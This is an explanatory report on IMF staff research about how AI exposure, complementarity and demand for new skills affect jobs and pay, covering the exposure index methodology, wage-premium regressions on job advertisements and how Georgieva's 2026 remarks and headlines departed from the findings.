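# The IMF's January 2026 findings on AI, wages and jobs, and its call to support workers

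## What the IMF said in January 2026

On 14 January 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) published *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future* (Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study of how employers' demand for new skills is changing pay and employment. The study linked growing demand for artificial intelligence (AI) skills to lower employment in the US occupations that AI can most easily take over. Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, wrote about it the same day in a blog post, *New Skills and AI Are Reshaping the Future of Work* (2026). The following week, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland, she compared AI's effect on the labour market to a tsunami. She wanted governments to retrain workers, redesign education and support people who lose their jobs. An IMF staff paper from June 2024 examined how taxes and public spending could share out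 the gains from AI.

### The IMF and its staff papers

Business Report's *Why the IMF is upgrading its global economic forecast for 2026* (2026) calls the IMF a "191-nation lending organization". Besides lending, the IMF's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists surveillance (monitoring members' economies), policy advice and "capacity development" (helping governments build their own expertise). Members are free to ignore the advice, except where a loan comes with conditions.

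Jobs directly affect the public finances that the IMF watches. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes the links. Governments tax wages, so if AI displaces many workers, revenue falls just as spending on benefits rises. Households that lose their pay may also stop repaying their loans, which would hurt banks.

The January study is one of the IMF's Staff Discussion Notes, which the IMF publishes to invite comments and debate. Each note has a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own and do not necessarily represent those of the IMF, its Executive Board or its management. An earlier note in the series, *Gen-AI* by Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues (2024), has a blunter disclaimer that the views should be attributed to the authors and not to the IMF. Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, the IMF's chief economist,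 authorised the January 2026 note for distribution, but that senior clearance does not make it IMF policy.

"The IMF found" is therefore shorthand for "some IMF economists found". Georgieva used the same shorthand when she wrote of "our latest analysis". The disclaimer separates the note's views from those of IMF management, which she heads, so her post gave the findings more institutional weight, but it did not make them an agreed position of the Executive Board. In February, the IMF summarised the note for a wider audience in *The Race for AI-Ready Workers* (2026), and the editors again added that the opinions did not necessarily reflect IMF policy.

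### Exposure, complementarity, vacancy data and fiscal policy

An occupation's exposure is how much its tasks overlap with what AI can do. An accounts clerk who types up invoices and answers routine emails all day has high exposure, while a roofer has very little. High exposure can help or hurt the worker.

AI's effect on workers in an exposed occupation depends on complementarity, meaning how likely AI is to assist them rather than replace them. *The Impact of AI and Future-Proofing the Economy* (2026), a background note for a meeting of EU finance ministers, gives judges and managers as examples of exposed workers whom AI can make more productive. A judge might use AI to sort thousands of pages of evidence but would still have to decide the case. Clerical work and some retail jobs are automatable because they have high exposure and low complementarity.

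For their job vacancy data, Jaumotte and colleagues used millions of online job advertisements collected by a company called Lightcast. If an advertisement for a data analyst asks for good communication, the database language SQL and Power BI (a program for making charts), Lightcast records each of these as a skill. Power BI counts as a new skill because it was almost absent from US advertisements in 2010-11 and has spread since. An AI skill is a new skill in using AI tools such as ChatGPT (a user skill) or in building AI systems (a developer skill). Vacancy data show what employers want but not whom they hire. Jaumotte and colleagues also warn that online advertisements over-represent professional and higher-skilled work, and that they can miss new skills in countries where firms mostly train and promote their own staff.

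Fiscal policy is a government's decisions on taxes, such as a tax on company profits, and on spending, such as unemployment benefit for a laid-off bookkeeper. According to its *Fiscal Policies* page, the IMF regularly advises member countries on these decisions.

### The two notes of 2024

Some of what Georgieva said in January 2026 came from a note on exposure to AI that Cazzaniga and colleagues published in January 2024. That note estimated that about 40 percent of jobs worldwide, and 60 percent in advanced economies, are exposed to AI. Jaumotte and colleagues repeat those figures in their 2026 note and credit the earlier one. Four of the eight people who wrote the 2026 note had also worked on the 2024 one.

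The fiscal note, *Broadening the Gains from Generative AI*, came out on 17 June 2024. In it, Brollo, Dabla-Norris and colleagues (2024) argued that governments could use taxes and spending to steer the technology and to cushion the people it harms. Because nobody knew how fast generative AI would develop, they advised governments to prepare for both business as usual and severe disruption. In an accompanying blog post, the IMF (2024) backed stronger taxes on income from capital. None of the note's seven authors worked on the January 2026 study that produced the employment finding.

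The IMF does not appear to have replaced the fiscal note since. Barhoumi and colleagues came closest in April 2026, covering much of the same ground, including how to tax capital and how to make benefits less dependent on employment. But they were summarising a two-day workshop with outside experts, and they too wrote under a disclaimer. They list a forthcoming paper on labour-market policy by three of the fiscal note's authors. When EU finance ministers met in Dublin in September 2026, their background note still relied on Brollo and colleagues for the point that tax systems can influence whether firms use AI to help workers or to replace them. The fullest IMF staff treatment of AI and taxes is therefore more than two years old.

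### The note and blog post of 14 January 2026

The IMF reported that about one job advertisement in ten in advanced economies, and one in twenty in emerging economies, asks for at least one new skill. In the United Kingdom and the United States, such advertisements offer roughly 3 percent more pay. US areas with more demand for new skills also gained jobs, chiefly for high-skilled and low-skilled workers, while middle-skilled workers gained little. Employers also offer more pay for AI skills, but demand for them has not raised overall employment. In automatable occupations, employment after five years was 3.6 percent lower in areas with high demand for AI skills than in other areas. Georgieva and the note both identify a particular danger for young people, because many entry-level jobs consist of tasks that AI can do.

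In her blog post Georgieva asked governments to do the following:

- Invest in training and in science, technology, engineering and mathematics where employers want more new skills than the workforce can supply. Her examples were Brazil, Mexico and Sweden, and she added that such countries may need to outsource work or rely on foreign-born workers.
- Encourage innovation, new firms and better access to finance where skilled people are plentiful and demand for them is weaker, as in Australia, Ireland and Poland. Poorer countries, which are often short of both demand and supply, need both sets of policies.
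- Help workers move to where the jobs are, through affordable housing and flexible working arrangements.
- Use competition policy to stop companies from building up market power by buying rivals for their staff.
- Improve social protection for people going through a difficult change of job, and help them back into work.
- Redesign education around skills that complement AI, and give workers at risk of displacement access to retraining.

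Jaumotte and colleagues had made similar recommendations, which were more specific in places. They wanted active labour-market programmes (public help with finding work, such as retraining and job-search assistance), possibly organised with unions. They also proposed more apprenticeships, stronger unemployment insurance and limits on non-compete agreements, which stop employees from leaving for a rival. Georgieva left these details out of her post. Neither she nor Jaumotte and colleagues proposed a change in taxes.

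The recommendations rest on weaker evidence than the findings. Jaumotte and colleagues compared the effects of new skills across US areas with different schools, housing rules and labour laws, but they state that they did not estimate the causal effects of those policies. Their advice is informed judgement, and they did not test, for instance, whether a retraining scheme gets displaced clerks back into work.

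### Davos, 20 to 23 January

On Monday 19 January, as the Davos meeting opened, the IMF raised its forecast for world growth in 2026 to 3.3 percent, partly because of investment in AI. In an interview with the World Economic Forum (2026) recorded the next day, Georgieva said the fear that AI would shrink employment "so far is not proven by data", though young people had reason to be scared about entry-level work. She also added to the requests in her blog post, asking for incentives for companies to train their own staff, and for electricity and internet connections in the many places that lack them.

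IANS's *A tsunami is hitting labour market with AI*, a news agency report of 21 January, says the IMF chief compared AI's effect on the labour market to a tsunami and called for investment in skills. According to TradeArabia's *AI ‘tsunami’ about to hit jobs, warns IMF chief* (2026), she was speaking in a fireside discussion at the United Arab Emirates pavilion. She was concerned partly because AI offers many more opportunities in some countries than in others.

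Georgieva used the tsunami image again on Friday 23 January, the closing day, in the panel discussion that most of the later coverage quotes. *Kristalina Georgieva*, Enoch's report for the broadcaster Arise, includes a long extract from her answer. She used "tsunami" to describe the effect she expected AI to have on jobs, with 60 percent in advanced economies "either enhanced or eliminated or transformed" and 40 percent affected globally. Her biggest worry was the lack of guardrails. She said that AI was moving very fast and that nobody yet knew how to make it safe or spread its benefits, and she told the audience to "wake up".

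Her talk of a tsunami on Friday can be reconciled with her "not proven by data" comment on Tuesday, although the two seem to conflict. On Friday she was describing how many jobs will change, and on Tuesday how many jobs there are in total. Someone who heard only one of these remarks would have had a very different impression of what the IMF thinks.

### Research findings, Georgieva's wording and the headlines

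The 40 and 60 percent figures include jobs that AI would improve. Georgieva kept that meaning on the panel when she put "enhanced" first in her list, but headline writers mostly dropped it. Enoch's report ran under a headline about AI "threatening" 60 percent of jobs, and in Gulf News, *AI tsunami could disrupt 40% of jobs worldwide, IMF chief warns* (Dayanand, 2026) replaced exposure with disruption. In Fortune, *‘Wake up, AI is for real.’* (Bove, 2026) applied Georgieva's tsunami comparison to people new to the workforce, although in Enoch's extract Georgieva is talking about the labour market as a whole. Bove also set Georgieva's remarks beside a consulting firm's count, unrelated to the IMF's research, of nearly 55,000 US job cuts in 2025 in which AI was cited as a factor.

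Georgieva also paraphrased the findings inexactly. On the panel she said that in advanced economies "one in 10 jobs is already enhanced" and that the people in those jobs earn more. The figure comes from Jaumotte and colleagues, who counted job advertisements rather than jobs and included new skills of every kind, from social media marketing to remote health care. AI skills appeared in just under 5 percent of US advertisements by 2025. The higher pay is what employers offered in the two countries where the data allowed a comparison.

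On Tuesday she offered the reassurance that the data did not show AI shrinking employment, citing the finding that employment rises by 1.3 percent for each percentage point of job advertisements that ask for new skills. That finding covers all new skills together, so it is not evidence about AI. For AI skills alone, Jaumotte and colleagues found no gain in overall employment and a loss in automatable occupations. Her conclusion still holds, since they did not find a fall in total employment either. She had correctly distinguished AI skills from new skills in general in her blog post six days earlier.

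Georgieva's panel remarks departed furthest from the research when she discussed the middle class. She said that jobs untouched by the change "are now paying less" and that the middle class would "inevitably" suffer. Jaumotte and colleagues found that middle-skilled workers had no statistically significant gains from new skills, which is different from a pay cut, and wrote that this was "potentially" contributing to a shrinking middle class. They did find modestly lower wages for a year or two in automatable occupations, but AI heavily affects those jobs, unlike the ones Georgieva described. Her earlier blog post, which reflects the research better, said the same trends "are not inevitable".

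### Georgieva's later remarks

Georgieva used the tsunami image again at the IMF and World Bank annual meetings in Bangkok on 12 October 2026. This time she called AI a "slow-moving tsunami", according to The Irish Times' *‘A slow-moving tsunami’* (2026), and extended her warning from jobs to tax revenue. A few days earlier, in Singapore, she had urged governments to train workers and make labour markets more flexible, according to Kurtenbach's *IMF chief urges countries to do more to curb debt* (2026).

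In *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, a blog post of 15 October, Georgieva (2026) repeated the 40 and 60 percent figures and saw "no apparent impact on the job market" so far, though she expected the nature of work to change faster. *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reported that on a panel the next day she called the net effect on jobs positive. But she said many of the new jobs are in low-paying services, so young people who would once have gone into routine professional work are serving coffee.

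## How the IMF works out which jobs are exposed to AI

To get their 40 and 60 percent figures, Cazzaniga and colleagues took an index that ranks occupations by exposure to AI, labelled the upper half "high exposure", and calculated the share of workers in those occupations. The figures are not based on surveys of employers or counts of people who already use AI at work. Cazzaniga and colleagues then used a second index to divide the exposed jobs by complementarity.

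### Matching AI applications to human abilities

Felten, Raj and Seamans published the exposure index in 2021. They started with ten applications of AI, such as image recognition and translation, and 52 human abilities, such as oral comprehension and inductive reasoning. The abilities come from O*NET, a US government database that describes nearly 1,000 occupations. They used crowd-sourced ratings of how closely each application relates to each ability. For example, oral comprehension is rated 0.89 for translation and 0.37 for image recognition (Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues, *Labor Market Exposure to AI*, 2023). An ability's overall exposure to AI is the sum of its ten ratings.

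An occupation's score is then a weighted average across its abilities:

exposure = sum of (A × L × I) ÷ sum of (L × I)

A is the ability's exposure to AI, L is how common the ability is in the occupation, and I is how important it is to the work. Both sums run over all 52 abilities. In an invented example, a job needs only oral comprehension, with an exposure of 5, and trunk strength, with an exposure of 1. The job scores 4.6 if oral comprehension carries nine-tenths of the weight and 1.4 if trunk strength does. Office jobs rank high and manual jobs rank low because of these weights.

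### Adjusting for complementarity

Pizzinelli and colleagues wanted to distinguish the exposed workers AI would help from those it would replace, and they argued that the difference depends on more than a job's tasks. Even if AI could do a job, people might not let it do so unsupervised, or it might need expensive robots to work where the job is done.

They therefore went back to O*NET, which also describes the conditions in which people work, and picked 11 of its 57 "work contexts". They added O*NET's "job zone", a five-step scale of how much education, training and experience an occupation requires. These 12 features form six components:

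- **Communication:** face-to-face discussions and public speaking.
- **Responsibility:** for other people's results, and for their health and safety.
- **Physical conditions:** working outdoors and working close to other people.
- **Criticality:** how serious a mistake would be, how freely the worker decides, and how often.
- **Routine:** how little of the job is already automated, and how unstructured the work is.
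- **Skills:** the job zone.

Each of the six components has a maximum score of 100. An occupation's complementarity, θ (theta), is the average of its six scores divided by 100. The values range from 0.31, for people who cut and trim materials by hand, to 0.78, for oral and maxillofacial surgeons, with a median of 0.58.

Pizzinelli and colleagues then reduce each occupation's exposure according to its complementarity:

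adjusted exposure = exposure × (1 − (θ − 0.31))

The hand cutters keep their full exposure score, an occupation at the median keeps 73 percent of it, and the surgeons keep 53 percent. A high adjusted score therefore indicates a greater risk of replacement. (The annex to the 2024 note misprints the formula, with a minus sign that would cut even the hand cutters' score by more than half.)

### A judge and a telemarketer

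Judges and telemarketers both rank near the top of the exposure index. Felten, Raj and Seamans later recalculated their index for language models alone in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (2023). Telemarketers ranked first, with a score of 1.926, judges 17th, with 1.646, and speech-language pathologists 80th, with 1.343. Judges and telemarketers both work mostly with language, so it makes sense that their scores are close.

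Judges and telemarketers differ greatly in complementarity. A judge speaks in open court, makes decisions that can send someone to prison, and needs long training. A telemarketer describes products and records customers' details, often from a script, and a mistake does little harm. Pizzinelli and colleagues place judges above the median for complementarity and describe telemarketers' complementarity as minimal, but they don't give either score. Suppose both jobs have an exposure of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and complementarity (θ) is 0.70 for the judge and 0.45 for the telemarketer. The judge's adjusted exposure would be 0.55 and the telemarketer's 0.77.

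Clerical workers are like telemarketers in this respect. Pizzinelli and colleagues found that managers and clerical workers are about equally exposed before the adjustment, but clerical workers are the most exposed broad group after it.

The judge's protection depends on what people will accept. Cazzaniga and colleagues say that society is currently unlikely to let AI make rulings without supervision, and they expect attitudes to vary. In a poor country with few doctors, for instance, patients might welcome a medical consultation with an AI system that patients elsewhere would refuse.

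### From occupations to shares of employment

Cazzaniga and colleagues based the 40 and 60 percent figures on the two separate indices, not the adjusted score. They split each index at its median and sorted workers into three groups. Lawyers and judges have high exposure and high complementarity. Telemarketers and clerks have high exposure and low complementarity, which makes their occupations automatable. Everyone else, from dishwashers to performers, has low exposure. The researchers did not divide this last group by complementarity, because it matters little whether AI would help or replace someone in a job where it has hardly any use.

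They then looked up how many people work in each occupation, using data for 142 countries from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work. The data sort workers into 72 broad occupational groups. They averaged the countries within each income group, giving more weight to those with more people of working age, so populous countries such as India count for far more than small ones.

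| Share of employment (percent) | High exposure, high complementarity | High exposure, low complementarity | Total exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 27 | 33 | 60 |
| Emerging economies | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Low-income countries | 8 | 18 | 26 |

Rich countries have more of both kinds of exposed job because they employ more professionals, managers and clerks. In India, more than 30 percent of workers are in agriculture and fewer than 5 percent are clerks. But more than two-thirds of exposed jobs in low-income countries are in automatable occupations, compared with a little over half in advanced economies.

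Total exposure also varies widely within each income group. It ranges from about 46 to 78 percent among advanced economies and from about 4 to 46 percent among low-income countries.

### Education, age and pay

Both teams used detailed surveys from Brazil, Colombia, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States to see who holds the exposed jobs. Education makes the largest difference. Pizzinelli and colleagues found that roughly 90 percent of college graduates in most of these countries work in high-exposure occupations, compared with fewer than 20 percent of people who did not finish high school. The United Kingdom is an exception, with about 40 percent of its least educated workers in exposed jobs.

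Graduates also have more to gain. In the United Kingdom, the share of workers in automatable occupations rises only from 26 percent among the least educated to 36 percent among graduates. The share in exposed jobs with high complementarity, which AI is likely to assist, rises from 17 percent to more than 50 percent. In all six countries, automatable jobs are spread fairly evenly across pay levels, while jobs that AI is likely to assist are concentrated among the highest earners.

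The link between age and exposure is less clear. Cazzaniga and colleagues found no common pattern across the six countries, partly because younger generations differ from older ones in education and in how many women work. Pizzinelli and colleagues noticed that the youngest workers tend to be less exposed than people in mid-career, but that those who are exposed are more often in automatable jobs. Jaumotte and colleagues go further in their 2026 note, writing that young workers, especially graduates, are more likely than older workers to be in automatable occupations. They support the point about graduates with figures for Brazil, the United Kingdom and the United States. This pattern is one reason economists have examined young people's hiring so closely.

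### Three figures for low-income countries

IMF sources have given three figures for the share of jobs exposed to AI in low-income countries. Cazzaniga and colleagues put it at 26 percent in a 2024 note. Jaumotte and colleagues cited that note in January 2026 but gave the figure as 28 percent, without explaining the difference. In October 2026 Georgieva said 23 percent, according to a report by allAfrica (2026) that gives no source for the number.

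Newer employment data or a different list of countries could explain gaps of this size, but none of the three sources confirms either explanation. The average gives more weight to populous countries, so removing a large one such as Bangladesh or Ethiopia could shift it by a few points. It would therefore be unwise to read the sequence as a trend.

Georgieva's explanation for the low figure is a bigger problem. According to allAfrica, she said that exposure is lower in poor countries because they are adopting AI more slowly. But the IMF's measure does not include adoption, as Cazzaniga and colleagues state, so faster adoption would not raise a country's score. Poor countries score lower because more of their people farm, build and do other manual work.

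Some evidence supports a different version of her argument. The IMF's method assumes that people in the same occupation do the same tasks everywhere, so a bookkeeper in Kampala has the same exposure as one in Toronto. *Workers’ exposure to AI across development stages* (2025) drops that assumption and uses information on the tasks people do in each country. By this measure, exposure in low-income countries was about 0.8 standard deviations (a measure of spread, here among US workers) lower than in high-income countries, largely because people in the same occupation do different work. Most of the variation between countries was associated with workers' computer use, education and skills. If these results are right, all three of the IMF's figures for poor countries are probably too high.

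### How the method shapes the results

The median cut-off strongly affects the headline numbers because it makes half of all occupations "highly exposed" by definition, whatever AI can do. The 60 percent figure roughly means that 60 percent of workers in advanced economies have jobs in the more exposed half of the list. That is a useful fact about rich economies, but it sounds much less alarming than "AI will affect 60 percent of jobs".

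The share of jobs counted as exposed depends heavily on the cut-off, and the index gives no basis for choosing one. Using US occupational codes, Pizzinelli and colleagues report that about 55 percent of employment is in occupations above the median for exposure, 26 percent is in the top quarter of occupations and 7 percent is in the top tenth.

Pizzinelli and colleagues wrote that the exposure index shows which occupations are more exposed than others, but that it is "not apt to provide a headline figure" for the number of exposed workers. They added that giving an absolute number would not be prudent at this stage. Three months later, all five researchers and three others published the note with the 40 and 60 percent figures in its summary. The note includes a caveat that the measures are relative, but it appears in the body of the text and was not repeated along with the figures.

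Small choices about classification can also change how exposed a job appears. Cazzaniga and colleagues cite surgeons as an example of high exposure and high complementarity, but Pizzinelli and colleagues place them in the low-exposure group. The difference probably arises because the international list of occupations groups surgeons with other specialist doctors, who do less manual work.

The ability ratings also predate ChatGPT. Felten, Raj and Seamans rated only "narrow" AI, meaning software that finds patterns in data and makes predictions, which includes text and image generators but not AI that acts autonomously or controls robots. Updating the ratings for language models might not change the ranking much, since Pizzinelli and colleagues found that the language-model version of the index relates to the components of complementarity in almost the same way as the original. A more serious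 problem is that the measure is relative, so it cannot show overall progress in AI. If AI became twice as good at everything, the ranking would stay the same, the median would fall in the same place, and the IMF would still report 60 percent.

Complementarity depends even more on judgement, because Pizzinelli and colleagues chose the 11 work contexts themselves. They tested the choice by removing one component at a time and concluded that no single component determines the results. That conclusion seems a little too strong, given the effect of removing the skills component. With all six components, complementarity has a weak positive correlation with exposure (0.17, where 1 would be a perfect match), but without skills the correlation turns negative (−0.21). They acknowledge that professionals would also fall noticeably in the ranking. The skills component measures how much education a job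 requires, so the finding that graduates hold the jobs AI will assist is partly built into the index. The finding may still be true, but the index is weak evidence for it.

Even a perfect measure of exposure would not predict job losses. In *Workers’ exposure to AI*, a brief for the ILO, Merola, Ernst and colleagues warn against reading exposure as a prediction of displacement, productivity gains or retraining needs. Firms may adopt AI slowly or not at all, and new technology also creates new tasks. People also change jobs. Among college-educated workers in Brazil and the United Kingdom who left occupations that are now automatable, more than a third moved to jobs with high complementarity. Jobs with high complementarity are not guaranteed to be safe either. A lawyer who cannot use AI may lose work to one who can, and if AI makes each judge much faster, a court may need fewer of them. Jaumotte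 and colleagues used vacancy data to test whether employment in automatable occupations has fallen.

### Other ways of measuring exposure

Other researchers' exposure indices mostly agree with the one the IMF uses. Pizzinelli and colleagues found that it correlates positively with an index based on AI patents and with one based on whether a language model could halve the time a task takes. They found a negative correlation with an index by the economists Briggs and Kodnani, but they had to reconstruct that index from a written description and advise caution about the result.

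The ILO's 2023 index, as Pizzinelli and colleagues describe it, classifies occupations by their tasks. An occupation is automatable if AI could do most of its tasks about equally well. If AI could do a few tasks well and most badly, the occupation is a candidate for "augmentation", meaning that AI would assist the worker. This method doesn't require guessing what society will tolerate, but it also leaves out the reasons people might insist on a human judge.

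The ILO's latest estimates are in *Disruption without Dividend?* (2026), a joint paper with the World Bank that covers 135 countries. Like the IMF research, it finds that developing economies have fewer automatable jobs. But it also finds that the potential for augmentation is comparable in developing and advanced economies, whereas Cazzaniga and colleagues put only 8 percent of workers in low-income countries in exposed jobs with high complementarity, compared with 27 percent in advanced economies. Some of this gap must come from the definitions, since a job can have a few tasks suited to AI without ranking in the top half for exposure. In its announcement of the paper, the ILO warned that disruption in poor countries may come before any productivity gains, because of gaps in digital access and differences in how people work.

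The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) compares what AI can do with what each job demands. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, the gap is smallest for office and administrative support, which fits the IMF's view that clerks are highly exposed. Production work and food preparation come next, although the IMF's index gives most manual work a low score. The OECD's measure takes account of robotics, which may explain the difference.

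A more direct approach is to look at what people use AI for. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) compares theoretical scores with records of how people use Claude, the AI assistant made by Anthropic. Computer programmers, market research analysts and financial analysts score high on both. Data entry keyers are among the closest matches to the IMF's idea of an automatable job, but the paper's evidence-based scores for them are consistently lower than those in the widely used index based on time savings.

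*Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) grades individual tasks. It moved 535 tasks from "directly exposed" to "not exposed", along with 3,149 others that an earlier benchmark had counted as exposed only if AI came with extra software. These include firefighters' radio reports to their superiors and lawyers' presentations to juries, and the records contain no use of Claude for either. It also moved 1,375 tasks from needing extra software to directly exposed, including a judge's reading of pleadings and motions. That reading may be highly exposed while other parts of a judge's job are not, and a single label for the whole occupation hides the difference.

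Usage data have the opposite weakness to the IMF's index. They show what people have done so far with one company's product, so a low number could mean either that AI is bad at a task or that few people in that line of work have tried it.

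## How new skills change pay and employment

Most of the January 2026 note concerns new skills of every kind, including AI skills. Employers offer more pay when they ask for a new skill, and growing demand for new skills appears to raise wages and employment in US local labour markets. However, AI skills on their own did not raise overall employment.

### Counting new skills

Lightcast's software copies job advertisements from more than 220,000 websites, including job boards and companies' recruitment pages. Employers often post the same vacancy in several places, so the software removes duplicates by comparing titles, companies and locations over the previous 60 days. It then searches each advertisement for more than 30,000 skills and adds the occupation, industry, location and any stated pay.

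Jaumotte and colleagues call a skill new if less than 1 percent of the US job advertisements that mention it between 2010 and 2024 date from 2010-11. For example, if 50,000 advertisements mention a program and 200 of them (0.4 percent) date from those two years, the program counts as new. The researchers also adjust for changes in the number of advertisements each year and drop skills that appear in fewer than 100. By this test, ChatGPT and TikTok are new skills but Microsoft Office is not. *New Skills, Higher Pay?* (Koll, Li and Tavares 2026), a companion paper by three of the note's eight authors, counts 2,046 new skills in the US data.

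A new skill in this sense is one that has spread, and it need not be difficult or advanced. Germany's ten fastest-growing new skills in 2024 include both generative AI and industrial dishwashers. Koll and colleagues' examples for elementary occupations, such as cleaners and labourers, include a code library for the programming language C++, which looks like a mistake by the software. Random errors of this kind would tend to make the measured benefits of new skills too small.

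One job advertisement in ten asks for a new skill in the four advanced economies studied (Denmark, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States), compared with one in twenty in the two emerging economies studied, Brazil and South Africa. More than half of the new skills are in information technology.

The gap between the two figures is partly due to method. Online job advertisements in Brazil and South Africa overrepresent skilled, formal work so much that the researchers reweighted them to match the actual mix of occupations. Without reweighting, Brazil's share would be about 3 percentage points higher and South Africa's about 10 points higher. The researchers did not reweight the headline figures for advanced economies, although doing so would lower them by about 2 points on average. If both groups were reweighted, the comparison would be closer to one in twelve against one in twenty.

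Coverage is much better in the United States. Koll and colleagues cite Lightcast's own estimate that since 2013 it has captured about 93 percent of the job openings in the official survey, with most of the gaps in small firms and union hiring halls. But among advertisements that state pay, low-skilled jobs are underrepresented (13.6 percent, compared with 19.4 percent of employment) and white-collar jobs, such as clerical work, are overrepresented (23.3 percent, compared with 17.8 percent). The proportion of high-skilled jobs is close to their share of employment.

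### Pay in near-identical advertisements

Software firms in San Francisco ask for new skills more often than cafés in Ohio, and they pay more for many other reasons. Jaumotte and colleagues therefore compared only advertisements for the same occupation in the same industry, county and year. They had 54.3 million US advertisements and 5.6 million UK ones from 2020 to 2024 with stated pay and all the other details they needed. Their equation is:

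log(wage) = β × N + C + P + K + error

N is 1 if the advertisement lists at least one new skill and 0 if it doesn't. C is a separate constant for every combination of occupation, industry, county and year, so β reflects only differences between advertisements that share all four. P accounts for whether the employer states pay by the hour, month or year. K accounts for the number of skills in the advertisement, because jobs that require more skills might pay more anyway. With K in the equation, β measures the difference in offered pay when a new skill replaces an old one.

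Job advertisements that asked for a new skill offered about 3 to 3.4 percent more pay. Koll and colleagues put average pay in the US advertisements at $30.68 an hour, so a 3.4 percent premium is worth about $1.04 an hour, or roughly $2,170 over a full-time year. The premium for four or more new skills was 8.5 percent in US advertisements and 15.1 percent in UK ones. New skills carried a premium in every broad type of occupation except low-skilled work in the United Kingdom.

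Part of the premium arises because firms that pay well are also more likely to ask for new skills. When Koll and colleagues compared advertisements for the same kind of job from the same firm in the same year, the US premium fell from about 3.4 percent to 2.4 percent. The premium for four or more new skills fell from 8.5 percent to 6 percent.

The premium shrinks further, to only about 1.4 percent, among advertisements that state one exact pay figure. Many employers state a range instead, and the researchers take the midpoint, so "$20 to $40 an hour" counts as $30. Koll and colleagues suggest that firms which post exact wages have more standardised pay, which would leave less room for a premium. Another possibility is that employers looking for new skills post ranges with high upper ends that few recruits receive.

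Even an exact wage in a job posting is only an offer, and the data do not show what the successful applicant earned. Koll and colleagues cite research by Hazell and Taska, who found that Lightcast's posted wages closely track the average pay of new hires in an official US survey. This is good evidence that posted wages are about right on average, but weaker evidence about a difference of 2 or 3 percent, which negotiation could easily widen or erase.

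The equation also leaves out the experience or education that the employer requires. An advertisement for a senior data analyst may list more new tools than one for a junior analyst, and the senior job will also pay more, though both jobs have the same occupation code. The premium therefore fairly describes what employers offer, but it doesn't show that taking a course in Power BI would raise someone's pay by 3 percent.

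### Which new skills pay

The effect on pay varies widely between skills. Koll and colleagues found that, within the same firm and year, new IT skills carry a premium of about 9 percent, and new skills in business and data analysis carry 4 to 5 percent. But advertisements that ask for new skills in media and communications, or in social and administrative work, offer about 3 to 4 percent less pay than comparable ones. One explanation they give is that some new tools standardise a job and make it easier to fill.

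Employers seem to pay for what a job involves rather than for a new title. Titles that first became common after 2010 came with pay about 0.3 percent lower on their own. When the advertisement also asked for a new skill, pay was about 3.6 percent higher.

Koll and colleagues also tried to isolate the new skills that come from technological breakthroughs. They counted the breakthrough patents related to the skills in each advertisement and used that count to predict whether the advertisement asked for a new skill. The estimated premium rose to between 11 and 63 percent, depending on the version, which seems implausibly high for a single new skill. The method assumes that patents affect pay only by making a new skill more likely to appear, but advertisements with many related patents probably ask for several valuable technical skills at once.

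For AI, Jaumotte and colleagues had ChatGPT sort the new skills into developer skills, user skills and skills unrelated to AI. In the United Kingdom both kinds of AI skill came with about 7.5 to 8 percent more pay. In the United States only developer skills had a premium of that size. Koll and colleagues' later estimates, which use a slightly different list of AI skills, show how much the US figures depend on the comparison:

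| Extra pay offered in US advertisements (percent) | Same kind of job, any firm (Jaumotte and colleagues) | Same firm and year, looser job match (Koll and colleagues) | Same firm and year, same kind of job (Koll and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer skill | above 8 | 9.2 | 5.9 |
| AI user skill | about 2 | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| New skill unrelated to AI | about 2.5 | 2.9 | 1.6 |

Developer skills pay well in all three columns. User skills, the kind most workers could realistically learn, pay no more than other new skills in two of the three. These premiums are far below some figures in the press. Bove (2026), in *AI productivity gains are making the rich richer*, cites a survey by the consulting firm PwC that put the premium for AI skills at 56 percent over similar jobs. Much of the difference in premiums may come from how strictly each study defines "similar".

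Premiums for new skills may also fade. Bloom, Hassan and colleagues (2020), in *The Geography of New Technologies*, followed 20 technologies across the United States and found that as each one developed, the number of related jobs grew but their average pay and education requirements fell. Koll and colleagues' results fit this pattern, because when they used a rolling three-year window to isolate recent skills, the premium in their strictest comparison rose from 2.4 percent to 4.3 percent. Workers who learn a new skill early probably gain more than those who learn it later.

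### From advertisements to local economies

Higher pay in some advertisements does not mean that a whole area is better off, since the employers could simply be hiring fewer people. To find out, Jaumotte and colleagues turned to commuting zones, which are groups of US counties within which most people both live and work. They measured how wages and employment in each zone changed between 2013 and 2023, using a large annual survey of US households. In simplified form, their equation is:

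Δ ln(Y) = δ × ΔS + controls + error

Y is the average hourly wage or the number of people in work, and Δ means the change over the decade. S is the percentage of advertisements that ask for a new skill. The coefficient δ is the approximate percentage change in wages or employment for each extra percentage point of S. The controls include each zone's education levels, age structure, unemployment and reliance on manufacturing. The researchers compare zones only with others in the same state.

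The difficulty is that growth can cause demand for new skills as well as the other way round. If a carmaker opens a plant, local wages rise and firms start advertising for people who know the latest software, but the software did not cause the boom. Jaumotte and colleagues deal with this by using a shift-share instrument, which predicts each zone's demand for new skills from information that a local boom could not have affected:

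Z = sum over occupations of (E × A)

E is the share of the zone's workers who were in an occupation in 2000, before the new skills spread. A is the share of 2013 California job advertisements for that occupation in which employers asked for new skills. The researchers make the same calculation with advertisements from the United Kingdom.

In an invented example, the only two occupations are software developer and cook. In California, 20 percent of job ads for developers and 1 percent of those for cooks list a new skill. A zone where developers made up 10 percent of workers in 2000 gets a score of 0.10 × 20 + 0.90 × 1 = 2.9. A zone where they made up 2 percent gets 0.02 × 20 + 0.98 × 1 ≈ 1.4. If wages later grow faster in zones with high scores, a local change such as a new car plant is unlikely to be the reason.

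Each extra percentage point of S raised average wages by 2.3 percent and employment by 1.3 percent. Over the decade S rose by 3.3 points, so the predicted gains are:

- Wages: 2.3 × 3.3 = 7.6 percent
- Employment: 1.3 × 3.3 = 4.3 percent

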